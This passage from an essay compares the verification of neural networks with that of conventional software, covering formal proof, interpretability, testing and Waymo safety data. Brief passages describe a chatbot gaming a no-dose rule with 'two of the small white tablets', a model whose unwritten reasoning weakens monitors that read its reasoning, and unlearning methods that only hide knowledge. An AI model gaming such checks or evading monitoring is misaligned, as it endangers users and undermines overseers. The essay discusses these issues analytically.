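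De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could only believe proofs about programs blindly or not at all, because the proofs are so long and dull that nobody reads them. In a *Letter to the Editor* the same year, Pomerantz thanked them for explaining why he, as a manager, should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) recounts Maurer's 1979 reply to De Millo and colleagues. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler, and that they could come to trust a verifier in the same way. De Millo and colleagues had also objected that users' requirements start out informal, so no proof can connect them to a formal program. Maurer agreed that showing a program is correct takes both a formal step and an informal one. Engineers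 now call the first formal verification and the second validation.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes another complaint about the 1979 paper in a note on his own *Letter to the Editor*. He thought the paper made some excellent observations but compared sensible engineering without verification to a kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI now make a similar complaint about their critics.

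In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm or an abstract machine, but only observation can show what a program will do on a real computer, because a running program is part of the physical world. Verification researchers protested that he had misrepresented their aims. Fetzer's point is correct, and the Mars lander illustrates it. But it applies to every program, so it gives no reason to treat neural networks differently from conventional software.

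### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that nobody has read

De Millo and colleagues mention that in 1945 the mathematician Hans Rademacher thought he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine reported it before the solution fell apart. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

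On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no paper for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

By the standards of 1979, nobody should have believed it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, for four reasons:

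1. Experts had carefully checked the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that this proof ends in exactly the statement from Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

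The last of these mattered because Lean had recently had faults. In July 2026, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, somebody published an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and a bug in Lean's proof checker let it through. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed another bug, which made Lean display a bogus proof of that theorem as checked. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past several different programs, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false theorem.

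Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that similar checks at the University of Waterloo confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also used AI models to draft an explanation for human readers. After two days, the draft was 265 pages long and still depended on 13 statements that it did not fully prove.

On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person for people to read. Torres recounts that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. The proof Alpöge released turned out to be easier to trust, even though nobody had read it. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that people would have to believe such a proof blindly. They were right that trust depends on a community, but here the community examined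 the statement and the checkers instead of the argument. They were also right that a proof should help people understand why a theorem is true, which this one has yet to do.

### Checking the output instead of the network

Nobody had to verify Claude before accepting its proof, because the checkers would have rejected an invalid proof from any source. This suggests a position between demanding proofs about networks and doing without proof. People can let an unverified network produce something, and accept it only if a small, trusted program confirms that it meets a specification. An unreliable network then slows the process but does not let errors through. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of yielding a valid proof, the network needs 100 attempts on average.

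The same method works for software. When Claude proved that a compression library returns the original data, users did not have to trust Claude. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI translate old C programs into Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and prove that both versions behave alike. The old program then serves as most of the specification. Dalrymple's first idea for demonstrating ARIA's new tools was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control. He says a proof checker is much harder for an AI model to cheat than a set of tests, because the model has to prove the program correct in all cases.

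Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He expects that machine learning will remain better than explicit code at the tasks it does best, and that people will want to use it for those tasks.

### Why this does not extend to perception or advice

A checker can approve an output only if the specification and the accompanying proof contain everything needed to judge it. They do for a theorem, but whether an eye-scan network's report of "no disease" is correct depends on the patient's retina. A cryptographic proof could confirm that a particular network produced this report from a particular photograph, but not that the report is correct. To judge that, the checker would need its own way of recognising disease, which would need testing on patients just as the network does.

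Engineers can sometimes prove things about the rest of a system that contains such a network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can define safety for a whole self-driving car even though they cannot define correct object detection. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Engineers might prove that the car always stops in time if its camera network reports a pedestrian at least 40 metres ahead, which leaves 15 metres for the brakes to respond. If the network mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow, the proof still holds but the car does not stop. Only tests on real roads can show how often the network makes that mistake.

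Dalrymple and colleagues consider an even harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on facts missing from the conversation. For example, a common painkiller that is safe for most people may injure a user who hasn't mentioned having kidney disease. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights.

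They could also replace "harmful" with something a program can check, such as a rule against naming doses of medicine. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail when an AI system is optimised to satisfy them. A chatbot trained to be helpful within this rule might learn to recommend "two of the small white tablets". A checker would correctly confirm that this answer names no dose, but a patient who followed it could still be poisoned.

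## Whether networks should face a stricter standard than other software

A "stricter" standard can mean at least three things. A regulator could permit a lower error rate, for instance by letting a hand-written screening program miss 10% of diseased eyes but a network only 5%. It could keep the same error rate but ask for more kinds of evidence, such as records of the training data or tests with deliberately altered images. Or it could require the developer to show that a network is safe before anyone uses it, whereas with other software users have to show that it is faulty.

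An argument for one of these demands may not support the others. For example, the difficulty of inspecting a network is a reason to test it more thoroughly, but not to demand that it make fewer errors than a program whose errors harm patients just as much.

### Boiten's case against networks

Boiten's article, *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024), takes the strictest position, that professionals should keep current AI out of serious use altogether. By current AI he means systems built on large neural networks, including language models. He spent the first 20 years of his research career in formal methods, where engineers rely on compositionality: they can understand a system from the meanings of its parts and the way the parts fit together. Boiten argues as follows:

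1. A large network has no internal parts whose roles relate to what the whole network does, so nobody can check it part by part.
2. Every computation involves the entire network, so no measure can usefully show how much of it a set of tests has covered.
3. Developers fix errors by retraining, which is not confined to the fault, and regression tests cannot reveal the new errors this introduces.
4. That leaves tests of the whole system, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.
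5. Professionals should therefore avoid these networks in any serious application.

The complaint is older than large language models. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) mentions a 2003 survey that concluded that neural networks did not fit the prevailing ways of developing and certifying software.

### Whether a network's parts have identifiable functions

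Until recently, many researchers would have agreed with Boiten about the parts. A neuron in an early image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Nick Cammarata, whose work had helped establish this view, rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

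His colleagues at the company Goodfire tested such descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents describe what makes a neuron respond, then gave only the description to another model, which could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than it sounds, because random text seldom has anything to do with a particular neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and used the description to simulate its strong responses. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.

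*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" when a prompt asks about either of two unrelated topics, who wrote the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

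Other researchers are less impressed. *Media Monitor* cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that standard methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything to explain. Tests like Goodfire's are a partial safeguard, since an invented description should predict a neuron's behaviour badly.

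Even if Cammarata is right, neural networks do not meet Boiten's requirement. A tax calculator may contain a function that calculates the exempt gain on a home sale. A programmer can state what it must return for every input, test it alone, and reuse it elsewhere without looking inside. Nobody can do this with a neuron whose description is only usually right, and small inaccuracies add up. If an answer depends on 100 neurons, and each description is independently right 99% of the time, all 100 are right only 37% of the time.

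Developers can, however, divide a system into several networks. IDx-DR has separate networks for different signs of diabetic eye disease, so testers could measure how well the bleeding network detects bleeding. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most networks are embedded in larger systems, which may have specifications of their own. Boiten himself accepts a network as a component if the rest of the system can reliably detect and manage its errors. He is right that engineers can't check the inside of a large network part by part, but they can still check many systems that way when the network is only one component.

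### Measuring coverage

Many networks use all of their neurons in every computation, but most of the neurons contribute very little. Tigges and colleagues studied a language model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could check that many by hand to explain a single token.

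Researchers have also looked for a substitute for code coverage. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed in *DeepXplore* counting how many neurons a set of tests activates. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, which supports Boiten's argument.

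Testers can still measure how well their cases cover the operating conditions. For an eye-scan network, four cameras, three age groups and five grades of disease make 60 combinations, and covering each with 50 patients would take 3,000 patients. If a combination has no patients, the testers know where their evidence is missing. But they can only list conditions they have thought of, whereas code coverage can reveal a branch that everybody had forgotten.

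### Local fixes and regression tests

A programmer can fix a tax calculator that uses last year's rate by changing one number. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to make similarly small changes to a language model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found layers that help the model recall a fact, then altered weights in one of them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single such edit can sometimes make a model much worse at unrelated tasks.

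Removing knowledge is harder still. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examines methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who tested such a model with ordinary questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone. More encouragingly, auditors could find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron before and after further training, much as a code reviewer reads only the lines that have changed.

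Boiten goes too far when he writes that regression testing is impossible. A developer can run the old test images through the retrained network and list every image that only the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls these cases negative flips and presents a way to train new versions with fewer of them.

Suppose retraining raises a network's accuracy on 10,000 images from 90% to 92%. The new version may have corrected 200 errors and added none, or corrected 500 and added 300. The developer can tell which happened by comparing the two versions' results image by image. But retraining can change the answer for any image, so the developer has to repeat the whole test after each update, with images from all the operating conditions.

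### What tests of the whole system can establish

The number of possible inputs hardly matters when testers want to estimate an error rate. Boiten calls testing the whole system a drop in the ocean, and testers can try only a minute fraction of the possible inputs, but a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as precise in a country of 300 million as in one of 3 million. Likewise, 3,000 independent cases without a failure put the same limit on the error rate however many photographs are possible, as long as the cases represent the ones the network will receive in use.

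He also objects that one correct answer from a system with random outputs does not show that the next will be correct. This is true, but testers can repeat each case many times or require the developer to hold the random draws constant.

Whole-system tests are not enough when the permitted failure rate is too low to measure, as in flight control, or when nobody can obtain a representative sample. Boiten's conclusion is convincing for such uses, but it is too strong for "any serious application", because a hospital that screens for a slowly progressing disease can measure how many cases a network misses and decide whether that is acceptable. He himself makes an exception for weather prediction, where people never expected certainty. He also concedes that software engineers have had less success with properties that emerge from a conventional system as a whole, such as its security.

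His premises are therefore good reasons to require extra evidence from a network's developer, including new tests after every retraining, but they do not show that a network should make fewer errors than a conventional program in the same job.

### The dead-end forecast

Boiten separately predicts that generative AI is a dead end. He expects exponential increases in data and effort to bring modest gains in plausibility but no fundamental gain in reliability, though he says he would be happy to be proved wrong.

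Two years later, Boiten's expectation of modest gains has proved wrong. A mathematician has since used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, and Claude has written 180 million lines of proofs about software. Boiten's doubts about reliability have held up better. Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models do noticeably worse on easy questions when they have to be right every time. People can rely on Claude's proofs because a separate program checks them. Boiten had hoped, among other things, that AI would be combined with theorem proving, so this success partly fits his view.

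The argument about verification does not depend on the forecast, because a more capable network can be just as hard to check and may be harder. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading that reasoning then have less evidence. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises detecting and explaining misbehaviour in current models over its older aim of breaking networks down completely into understandable parts.

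### Sensitivity to small changes

Another argument for strictness is that tiny changes to an image can flip a network's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how small changes add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 brightness values. Take a neuron whose weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε = 1/255 and lowers all the others by the same amount. The neuron's sum then changes by

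ε × n × 0.01 ≈ 5.9.

If the changes are equally large but their directions are random, most of them cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only

ε × √n × 0.01 ≈ 0.015.

An attacker can therefore have nearly 400 times as much effect as random noise from a camera.

Conventional software can be just as sensitive to small changes in its input. One extra dollar of income can end a tax credit, and one wrong character in a password locks a user out. But the tax credit's limit is written in the law and the code, while nobody chose the points at which a network changes its answer. Conventional programs also have weaknesses that nobody chose, such as the PHP flaws of October 2026. Regulators have good reason to require simulated attacks on either kind of software if outsiders can tamper with its inputs, as they can with a spam filter. Such tests matter less in a clinic that photographs its own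 patients.

### Open-ended use

A chatbot's users can ask it anything, so its developer cannot specify its operating conditions in advance. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper in which Elhage and colleagues observed that creators and users still discover new capabilities in a large model, some of them harmful, years after its training. The rule of three helps little here because it applies only to the population from which the testers drew their cases.

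Spreadsheets and programming languages are open-ended too, and nobody approves them for every possible use. But their makers can specify what each operation does, and users write the formulas or programs that combine these operations. A spreadsheet has no unplanned behaviour comparable to a neural network giving medical advice.

This is a strong reason to ask for more evidence about general-purpose models, and to approve them only for particular uses that testers can sample. It doesn't apply to an eye-scan network that only grades photographs from specified cameras. A rule for all neural networks would therefore be too broad.

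### One error in many places

When thousands of hospitals use the same network, they all get the same errors. If two doctors each independently miss 3% of cases, they will both miss the same case only 0.09% of the time (0.03²). Running the same network twice doesn't give this protection, because it makes the same errors both times.

This weakens one justification for approving IDx-DR, that repeated screening gives it more chances to catch a case it missed. The system missed 12.6% of cases in its US trial. If its errors were independent from one year to the next, it would miss about 1.6% of cases twice in a row. If it consistently overlooks a certain type of eye, the figure could be close to 12.6%. It will catch some of these cases later, because the new photographs differ or the disease has worsened, but the trial did not measure how many.

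Driverless cars have the same problem. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to a report that Waymo, the largest US operator, recalled almost 3,900 cars for driving into freeway construction zones. One bad driver would have endangered far fewer people, although fixing a fleet's software is easier than retraining thousands of drivers.

Any copied program shares this feature. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Regulators could reasonably require gradual releases and close monitoring of any widely used system, whether or not it contains a neural network.

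### Standards that follow the harm

Supporters of equal treatment want the standard to depend on what a failure can do, not on how the software works inside. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, already works largely this way. Engineers first estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety system and how often people could tolerate it. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would become dangerous once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate an explosion once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most

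10 / 50,000 = 0.0002

of the occasions when it is needed. That puts it at level 3 of four, which covers probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Level 1 allows up to 1 in 10.

A rule of this kind can be lenient as well as strict. The FDA had good reason to approve IDx-DR for a slowly progressing disease, although the system missed too many cases to reach even level 1.

However, two systems can face the same permitted failure rate while their developers use different methods to show that they meet it. IEC 61508 also rates methods of developing software, and its 2010 edition highly recommends formal proof only at level 4. It advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest. That advice predates modern neural networks, but allowing different methods for the same target is sensible.

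### Accuracy without an explanation

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that carefully measured accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it works. They have also trusted treatments because the theory behind them was plausible, and trials later showed that they did not help. If patients can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands, London sees no general reason to refuse a network because it is not fully understood either.

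*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler system trained on the same data had produced a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, but that was because hospitals gave them intensive care at once, and sending them home could have killed them. The researchers rejected the network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect it to find out what else it had learned.

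An accuracy test on past patients would not have exposed this error, because the prediction was correct for patients who received intensive care. A trial that measured what happened to patients when doctors followed the network's advice could have exposed it, though at some risk to the participants. London's comparison with drugs is therefore convincing only if a network's developer tests it the way regulators test drugs, by its effect on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that such testing is still rare for medical AI.

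### Whether a double standard needs a reason

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people often expect more transparency from algorithms than from humans. A judge or doctor can give reasons for a decision but cannot report what happened in their brain, and those reasons may not be the real causes. Zerilli and colleagues argue that it should usually be enough for an algorithm to give the kind of reasons people give each other, and that anyone who asks for more needs to justify it.

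Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that challenge in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), arguing that some situations call for greater transparency from algorithms. They discuss automated transport as an example. The need might arise after a crash. An investigator can learn a good deal from a driver who says the sun was in their eyes, because people know from experience how glare affects drivers. Engineers would learn much less from a similar sentence produced by a car's software. They need to know which part of the system failed, and whether every other car in the fleet will fail in the same way.

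The dispute is about algorithms and people, so neither side settles how strictly networks should be verified compared with conventional programs. A stricter standard for networks still needs a reason beyond the fact that they are neural networks. One such reason is that nobody can tell which other patients an error affects, but that reason would also apply to a conventional program that nobody can understand any more.

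### The cost of barring a better network

Strict rules can also harm people. Suppose 100,000 patients have a disease. A regulator permits a conventional program that misses 3% of them and bars a network that misses 1%, though both raise the same number of false alarms. The program misses 3,000 patients and the network would have missed 1,000, so the ban results in 2,000 more missed cases.

This calculation assumes the 1% is right. If the network missed two out of 200 patients in a trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. At the upper end it would miss about 3,600 of the 100,000, more than the program would. If it missed 20 out of 2,000, the upper end is only about 1.5%, and the network looks clearly better. Here, running a larger trial is more useful than lowering the permitted error rate.

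A larger trial does not help if conditions change afterwards. Let q be the probability that the network will miss 10% of patients in ordinary use, perhaps because hospitals have different cameras, and suppose that otherwise it will miss 1%. The expected number of missed cases is

1,000 × (1 − q) + 10,000 × q = 1,000 + 9,000q.

This equals the program's 3,000 when q = 2/9, or about 22%. A regulator who only wants to minimise expected missed cases should permit the network if the risk is lower than that and bar it if higher.

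Monitoring changes the answer considerably. If hospitals noticed the high miss rate after 10,000 patients with the disease and went back to the program for the other 90,000, they would miss 1,000 + 2,700 = 3,700 patients in the bad case instead of 10,000. The expected number of missed patients becomes 1,000 + 2,700q, and the network is the better choice up to q ≈ 74%. To notice the problem, hospitals would have to pay experts to examine a sample of the patients the network had cleared.

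The program's 3% deserves the same scrutiny. If its developer measured it on one hospital's patients ten years ago, it may be no more certain than the network's 1%. A regulator who adds a margin for uncertainty only to the network's figure applies a double standard.

### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars provide some of the best data on a system that relies on neural networks and can kill people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four US cities from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 22% of the 736 crashes, which involved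 various companies' cars.

In about 50 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars were involved in 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's study found large differences between cities. In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but it was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

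The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill. The complaint is fair against anyone who wants to ban the cars because of a single crash. But the average driver, as TechSpot notes, includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the IIHS study does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver.

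The data also provide little evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the companies' reports. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a fatal crash rules out only rates above about 6 per 100 million miles, while the US rate on all roads is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo would have needed about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below even that.

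By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered about 271 million miles, and the company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo is assessing its own product, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. Part of it may come from empty cars, since a crash cannot injure anyone inside them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

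Driverless cars should be compared with human drivers, because nobody has written a conventional program that recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does. But good results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so the study could not have revealed the problem with freeway construction zones that later led to the recall.

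Regulators could get better evidence at little cost by requiring companies to report mileage. US companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any of its competitors.
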